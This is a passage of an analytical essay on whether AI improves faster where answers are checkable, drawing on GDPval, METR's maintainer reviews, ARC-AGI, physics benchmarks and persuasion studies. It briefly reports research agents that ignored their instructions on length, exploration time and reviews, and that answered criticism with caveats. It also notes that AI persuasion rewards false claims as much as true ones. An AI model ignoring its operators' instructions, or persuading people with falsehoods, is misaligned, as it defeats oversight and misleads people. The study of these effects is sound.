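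The ranking is also imprecise. Each of an occupation's five tasks counts for a fifth of the result, so losing every comparison on one task lowers a model's score by up to 20 points. The score also depends on which tasks are chosen. Transformer gives the example of recreation workers: a camp director might spend much of the day managing activities and equipment, while someone at a city community centre mostly schedules rooms and does paperwork.

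GDPval leaves out much of what makes law and medicine depend heavily on judgment. It excludes tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge, communication with other people or access to personal information. A nursing task can produce a report, for example, but it can't involve talking with a frightened patient. However, a lawyer who reviewed the legal tasks found them realistic, with ambiguous facts and business goals to weigh alongside the law.

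Models did worse than people on tests that come closer to such judgement. They scored below senior doctors on script concordance tests and below human candidates on the Indian exam for advocates, but those models are now more than a year old.

### Agreement and presentation

Two experts who judged the same piece of work in GDPval agreed 71% of the time, with "better" versus "equally good" counted as half an agreement. Random disagreement pulls a win rate towards 50%, so it can't explain a rise from 48% to 85%, and it may understate a strong model's lead.

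A preference that the judges share is harder to correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1's win rate by type of file:

| Type of work delivered | Claude Opus 4.1's win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% |
| PDF | 46% |
| PowerPoint slides | 48% |

GPT-5 did better than Claude on plain text, with 22%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude was particularly good at layout and GPT-5 at following instructions, so much of Claude's overall lead may come from how its work looks. But plain-text tasks also come from different occupations than the other tasks, which could explain part of the pattern.

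Changing one model's instructions gives better evidence. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its files to images, inspect them and fix any faults. The new instructions raised its win rate by 5 points and eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. The instructions also included checking the work for correctness, so better layout may not account for the whole gain.

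A narrow loss also counts the same as a dangerous mistake in a win rate. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they called about 3% of it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. They rated another 26% unfit for use and about half acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They thought GPT-5 should have won in the remaining 23%. In medicine, a model could win most comparisons and still be unsafe if its few catastrophic answers are hard to spot.

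### Short tasks and the cost of checking them

GDPval's tasks are short compared with a lawsuit or the treatment of a chronic illness. Models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Models would therefore look weaker in a field with longer tasks, even if its answers were equally checkable.

The experts who worked on GDPval estimated that the 220 tasks take a median of 5 hours, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the same tasks, based on estimates that the data company Snorkel AI added later. The paper also introduces 83 longer tasks, with a median of 4 hours and six reference files instead of one. It has not yet reported how models perform on them.

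The time that experts spent on grading shows what it costs to lack an automatic check. A professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as:

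expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

For GPT-5, this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If checking took no time, the total would be 251 minutes and the professional would work 1.6 times as fast. With GPT-4o, the professional would be slower than without a model, because reviewing its work takes more time than its occasional successes save. Software tests can run in seconds, so programmers can benefit from a model of a given quality sooner than lawyers can. AI may therefore seem to lag in law and medicine partly because it saves less time there, even where its work is equally good.

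### Model against model

Newer results mostly compare models with one another. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which models have web access and are given Elo ratings based on blind comparisons of their work. As with Codeforces ratings, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which includes models released up to November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points. Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro are within 10 points of it, well inside the margin of error of about 25. Scores are set relative to a DeepSeek model fixed at 1,600 points, which Claude Opus 5.5 should beat in about 82% of comparisons. The leaderboard doesn't include professionals, so its scores can't be used to estimate how often either model would beat a lawyer.

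The ratings show that progress in mathematics does not always bring progress in professional work. Although GPT-6 Astra nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of this benchmark, so it should win only about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra's lower rating may reflect shorter work more than weaker ability. On another test, of reasoning over long professional documents, Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts and Sol did so in 27%.

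### Rubrics written by professionals

Other benchmarks cover fewer professions in more depth, and grade each answer against a rubric instead of comparing it with another piece of work. *PRBench* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, has more than 1,100 tasks in law and finance and over 19,000 criteria, all written by experts. Models have improved steadily on it, but they often reach conclusions through incomplete or unclear reasoning. This is a serious fault in legal work because a client or judge has to be able to follow the argument.

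*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 cases for each of four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, lawyer at a large firm and primary care physician. GPT-5 scored highest, with 67.0% across the four. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a harder test with 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, in which models have to find the relevant files and work across several applications. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 24.0%.

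The newer models scored much lower on the second test, even though three of the four professions were essentially the same, so scores depend heavily on the kind of work, even within one profession. Part of the drop could come from stricter marking, since the second test counts only whether a model passes a task on its first attempt. If a model meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, independently, it earns 90% of the points on average but meets all ten on only 35% of tasks.

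Neither test includes programmers, so the results can't show whether AI's expertise in law and medicine lags behind its expertise in coding. A rubric score also doesn't show how a professional would have done. A good lawyer who leaves out points she considers obvious might score well below 100%.

Some of these tests now combine a rubric with a check for fabrication. Harvey, a legal AI company, has a benchmark of 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, three judges grade the work against each criterion, and a separate check compares it with the source documents. Work that contains a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. This makes one part of legal work more checkable, but the judges still have to assess the quality of the argument.

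### The same code under two standards

Law and coding differ in subject, training data and how work is marked. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied coding alone and varied only the marking. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make 18 changes to two large open-source software projects. They first ran the project developers' own tests, which the model could not see. Its code passed all the tests for a change 38% of the time.

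The researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work. They recorded these faults:

| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
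| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the code worked but a weak sign of its other qualities, although four submissions are too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers estimated that each passing submission needed another 26 minutes of human work, whereas the original developers took 1.3 hours on average to make a change from scratch.

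METR's staff did the reviewing in that study, but for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified and decide which changes to accept. The maintainers reviewed 296 submissions by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers approve 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50%.

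After this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower on average with maintainers than with automated tests. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the submissions that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem.

This gap supports the hypothesis less than it may seem to. The main analysis counted a solution as acceptable only if it had also passed the tests, so the maintainers' standard was always stricter. Models would score lower on it even if they had learned every aspect of programming equally well. Human developers can also respond to a reviewer's comments, while each model had one attempt. METR therefore does not claim that models cannot satisfy maintainers.

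The hypothesis makes a clearer prediction about the rate of progress, which should be slower for qualities that tests can't measure. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so models can improve at something that tests don't measure. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Artificial Analysis now runs FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them, which should give more current evidence.

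### Research questions without a score

AI research also includes both checkable and open-ended work. Agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own) have beaten experts at tasks with a numerical target, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could also answer a research question that has no such target.

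One test used the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The answers were not yet online, so the AI agents could not have memorized them or looked them up. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

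The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed ideas close to the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same faults.

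The authors knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Reviewers of AI papers also often disagree. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same submissions, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Differences in taste are unlikely to explain scores this low. But two papers are a very small sample, and no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models.

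The agents' successful engineering and poor research fit the hypothesis, since an agent can run its code to see whether it works but has no similar test of whether a finding is worth publishing. Yet the agents did get criticism of their research, because they asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times. No review recommended acceptance, and the reviews pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A critic that can recognise a weak design is therefore not enough if the agent doesn't know how to design a better study.

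Some of the failures also involved rules that a program could easily check. The agents exceeded the paper's length limit and ignored instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. They spent less than half of their budget for model use, although they could see how much was left and the instructions encouraged them to use it. A lack of checkable answers can't explain these mistakes, which may have more to do with the difficulty of managing a project over several days.

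## Cases the hypothesis fails to predict, and rival explanations

The hypothesis does not explain why AI agents would exceed a paper's length limit, since a program can count pages. In larger exceptions, models have scored close to zero on tests that a program marks exactly and have become good at skills that no program can mark. The low scores count against the hypothesis only if developers could have used the checks for training, and the successes do so only if the skills really had no usable reward.

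### Games that models could not play

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a set of simple games that test how well AI handles unfamiliar situations. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, makes one move at a time, and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished. At the release in March, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

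These games meet all three of Karpathy's conditions for practice. A program can restart a game immediately, run it at 1,000 frames a second and detect a win. On a simple reading of the hypothesis, models should have been good at them.

The scoring is harsh, which exaggerates the failure. For each level that a model completes:

level score = (moves a typical successful person needs / moves the model needs)²

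The official test stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as humans use. A model that finished every level just before this limit would score only about 4%.

Scores then rose quickly. The July and September figures come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date in 2026 | Model and set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 0.5% |
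| July | Claude Opus 5, standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's memory features also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large benefit for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize found a similar effect in Astra. With the memory features on, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Much of its remaining shortfall on the standard test therefore came from limits on what it could remember during a game.

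A program can mark a task exactly and still give a model nothing to learn from, which is a likelier reason for earlier models' near-zero scores than memory alone. The foundation aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts. Eight random attempts at such a level would include a win less than 0.1% of the time, and a model learns nothing from a group of eight failures. The games in the official test are also private and deliberately unlike the public examples, so developers can't practise on them directly.

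Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. The low starting score is good evidence that checkable tasks aren't always easy for AI, but the fast rise makes the benchmark a poor counterexample to the hypothesis, which is about how quickly AI improves.

### Research physics and faulty marking

Physics looked like a more lasting exception. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2025) describes 71 unpublished research problems by more than 50 physicists, who compare them to warm-up exercises for junior graduate students. Each answer is a number, a formula or a short Python function that a program can test. GPT-5 first had the top score, 5.7%, or 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. Artificial Analysis later measured 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still low for questions with definite answers.

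Most of that shortfall now seems to come from the marking. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review 56 of the 70 problems in CritPt's private test set. The physicists derived their own answers because the official ones were not available to them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers on the original questions, and 87.5% after the physicists repaired some questions and dropped two.

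The 14 unreviewed problems might be harder, but even if the model had failed all of them, its score on the full set would have been about 66%, twice the reported figure. The new answer key may also contain mistakes, but these would lower the model's score unless they happened to match its own mistakes.

The researchers could not see how the official program had marked each CritPt answer, but they found clear marking errors elsewhere. One question in PHYBench, another physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The answer key has √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). These are equal, but the marking program gave the model no credit. On three benchmarks with questions from public sources, reviewers examined 152 cases in which the model had apparently failed and found the model at fault in only four.

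The corrected scores also exclude some questions, which could inflate them. This is less of a problem for CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, because reviewers kept 49 of its 50 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on it rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after correction. Weaker models still have room to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 54.6% on the corrected CritPt.

Physics therefore shows that a formalizable field can have a bad verifier. Such a field can lag even though its answers are exact, because training takes more samples. If a checker rejected 70% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, and half the model's answers were right, developers would need about 5.7 times as many samples as with perfect marking.

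### Persuasion, translation and conversation

Persuasion is the best-known example of AI advancing in a skill that no program can check against an answer key. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

However, persuasion does have a usable reward. Researchers can count the money a person donates, or measure a change of opinion by asking the same question before and after a conversation. But attempts are hard to repeat, because each one needs a person, who can hear an argument for the first time only once. Persuasion therefore meets Karpathy's condition of a score for each attempt better than his conditions of a fresh start and many attempts.

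The reward also measures how much money an argument raises, not how good the argument is, and a false claim may raise as much as a true one. A model could become very persuasive and still give bad legal advice, so success at persuasion is weak evidence that AI will soon master legal judgment.

Translation has a different substitute for an answer key in the enormous number of published translations, which a model can learn to imitate. A program can also compare a new translation with a professional's, although it may undervalue a good translation that uses different words. For conversation, developers can use reward models, which worked about as well as answer keys even in some mathematics training.

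Each of these skills had some source of feedback, but they still count against the strict version of the hypothesis, in which AI advances quickly only where a program can check whether an answer is right. They also suggest that AI may not need a verifier in a field with many good examples.

### Knowing when an answer is wrong

If practice with a verifier teaches a model to recognise its own mistakes only in the fields it has practised, its confidence should be most informative in mathematics.

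Cacioli's study of 33 models found the opposite. Each model answered MMLU questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model rates its three right answers 95, 90 and 70, and its two wrong answers 80 and 60. The right answer has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Ratings unrelated to correctness would give an AUROC of 0.5.

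The average was 0.750 in applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, compared with 0.662 in natural science and 0.655 in formal reasoning. Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, and applied subjects had the highest average every time. They also had the lowest accuracy, so easier questions don't explain the result.

Cacioli suggests that professional questions often depend on one specific fact, and that a model may have a clearer signal of whether it knows that fact. In mathematics, a series of plausible steps can end in a wrong answer without any such signal. Cacioli did not look inside the models, so this is a guess.

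The result counts only modestly against the hypothesis. The prompt didn't ask for reasoning before the answer, and a trained model would check its work during that reasoning. Cacioli also didn't compare the same models before and after RLVR. The pattern holds for broad groups of questions but not reliably for individual models, and the difference was not statistically significant when Cacioli ranked subjects individually. MMLU's legal and medical questions also have answer keys, so the result doesn't show that models can detect their own poor judgment in cases without one.

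### Six rival explanations

Other differences between fields could also explain the uneven progress. The table shows how each could do so and gives an observation that would favour it over checkability.

| Explanation | Mechanism | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Pretraining teaches more where good text is plentiful | The gap exists before reinforcement learning, and more text narrows it |
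| Laboratory attention | Developers spend more on some fields | Equally checkable tasks improve at different speeds, depending on spending |
| Rare facts | Models lack facts that seldom appear in their training text | Supplying the facts closes the gap |
| Missing perception or contact | Written cases omit what a professional sees, hears or asks | A full written description closes the gap |
| Task length | Small mistakes accumulate over many steps | Scores fall with length when subject and marking stay the same |
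| General ability | One underlying ability raises every score, and some tests are harder | Progress depends on a test's difficulty, however it is marked |

**Training text** explains the early records well. GPT-4 did well on professional exams before models could do competition mathematics, and its exam skills came mainly from pretraining. Training text explains the later jump in mathematics less well, because it came with the first reasoning models. The same is true of progress on visual puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ordinary language models still did poorly in 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original puzzle set, despite years of growth in training data. Scores rose when models began to reason at length.

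The foundation treats text and checkability as complementary. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. On this view, a model that had read no law would gain little from a program that graded legal arguments perfectly.

**Laboratory attention.** *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that collecting expert knowledge and building verifiers is expensive, so companies will start where they expect a profit. In chess, a program can restart the game, play it millions of times and identify the winner each time, and specialised chess programs have long been stronger than any person. Developers of general language models could use the same reward but have little commercial reason to do so. Karpathy's "labs care" amendment covers cases like this.

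If checkable tasks are cheaper to train on, companies will spend more on them, and checkability will still be the original cause of the faster gains. Companies' attention is a rival explanation only where spending differs for another reason, such as market size.

**Rare facts.** This explains better than checkability does why longer thinking did little for easily marked questions about obscure facts.

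**Missing perception or patient contact.** *ARC-AGI-3* offers some evidence on perception. In one version of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with software that researchers built for such games. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that the model could read the grid well enough but lacked a strategy. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the software.

In medicine, a fair test would give one model the complete findings and make another gather them from the patient. If the first did far better, lack of contact with patients would explain part of the gap. But it isn't the whole problem, because Murphy and Saenz's model learned to request too few findings even when it could get all of them in writing.

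**Task length.** A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. This fits the fall in win rates on longer GDPval tasks. Zhu and colleagues also found more promising results on the smaller steps of a CritPt problem than on the complete problem.

Checkability can also affect how well AI handles long tasks. A programmer's tests may reveal a mistake at step 20, while a lawyer's mistake may stay hidden until a court rules. To separate the effect of checkability from that of task length, researchers would have to compare long tasks that have checks along the way with equally long tasks that don't.

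Some models may have more general ability, which would make them better at everything. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 22 models on 820 problems written by mathematicians, programmers and specialists in law, medicine and finance. It estimated each model's ability on a scale where one unit multiplies the odds of a good score by about 2.7 on a question of typical sensitivity. The models spanned roughly three units, which multiplies those odds by about 20. A single model's ability usually varied by only a few tenths of a unit between categories, and a difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 1.35.

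Patel and colleagues attribute this stability to the problems, most of which require several kinds of reasoning at once. The stability may not hold for narrower tests. It is also easier to explain which models do best with a general factor than to explain which fields improve fastest. Suppose three successive models score 40%, 60% and 90% in mathematics and 40%, 50% and 60% in law. Their ranking is the same in both subjects, but scores rose by 50 points in mathematics and 20 in law.

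### Comparing similar tasks

The rival explanations overlap, so the most useful comparisons hold one factor fixed. GPQA, for example, uses the same marking for physics, chemistry and biology, yet o1's gains over GPT-4o were much larger in physics than in the other two.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contrast more sharply, even though a program can mark both exactly and neither requires specialist knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), but 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at the same reasoning effort.

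Practice is a likely cause of the gains on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of fixed puzzles in a format that had been public since 2019. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3, its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor ARC's number-to-colour code, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* also suggests that synthetic puzzles may account for most of the gains.

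This pair is imperfect evidence for the attention explanation. ARC-AGI-3 games require exploration and memory, and the scoring penalises wasted moves. The code for the colours proves that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much its developer trained on it.

FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* reports car repair results from Partly, a company outside the large laboratories that trained a model on repair data over six years. Answers to the first two tasks below are either right or wrong. In the third, experts rarely agree about what a repair plan is missing, and the score is the share of a model's suggestions that matched work the repair shop later added.

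| Task | Partly's model | Best general model | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the exact version of a car | 95% | 20% | 76 |
| Find the exact replacement part | 75% | 63% | 1.8 |
| Suggest work missing from a repair plan | 37% | 17% | 2.9 |

The general models scored low on the first task, even though they had the vehicle's identification number and could search the web. The task was possible, since human reviewers got only 18 of 250 cars wrong on their first choice. The models' result shows how far AI can lag on a checkable task when few developers work on it.

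The hypothesis doesn't predict that Partly's advantage would be larger in repair planning than in finding parts, since only finding parts has definite answers. Access to facts could explain more, because Partly had licensed data from over 50 vehicle brands. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the company's attention from the effect of rare facts, because its investment bought those facts. Partly also published the figures to promote its own product, so they need independent confirmation.

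The opposite comparison would keep spending equal and vary only the subject. Su and colleagues' training experiment came close to this, and the odds of a right answer rose equally in mathematics and in exams from 48 subjects. This suggests that, for questions with an answer key, unequal effort may explain much of the difference between fields.

### When the hypothesis can no longer fail

Whenever AI lags on a task with checkable answers, a common reply is that it will improve once someone trains it on that task. Results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 make this plausible. AI did poorly on both at first, but Claude Opus 5 has now reached 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second.

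The reply can be tested if someone can measure the training separately from the result. It could be false, for example because a model succeeds too rarely to learn. Practice can also fail to help, as seemed to happen with eight of the 18 models that Hu and colleagues examined.

This reply can't be tested if the only evidence that developers trained AI on a task is that it improved. Every checkable task where AI improves then counts as one that developers trained it on, and every one where it lags counts as one they haven't tried yet. A defender of the hypothesis can also dismiss any success at a hard-to-check skill by claiming that a hidden reward produced it. If both replies are allowed, no result could count against the hypothesis.

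It would be possible to avoid this by classifying tasks before seeing the results. Suppose researchers choose 40 tasks, half of them checkable, and record which ones developers train on over the next year. They might find:

| Type of task | Improved with training | Improved without training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60 points |
| Hard to check | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 20 points |

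These invented results would support the hypothesis, because training helped checkable tasks more. If training added 60 points in both rows, attention would be the better explanation. Both rows would also need similar amounts of training, since ten times as much practice on checkable tasks could produce the same pattern.

Without developers' spending figures, outsiders can run this test only on smaller models with published training data.

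Tests in a new format offer another way to check the reply. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, models that did well on the older puzzles scored below 1% on it, as one would expect if their skill depended on practice with the older format. GPT-6 Astra may be an exception. With OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalization, but practice on similar games could also explain the result. Astra's first score on a new format without public examples would help to distinguish between these explanations.
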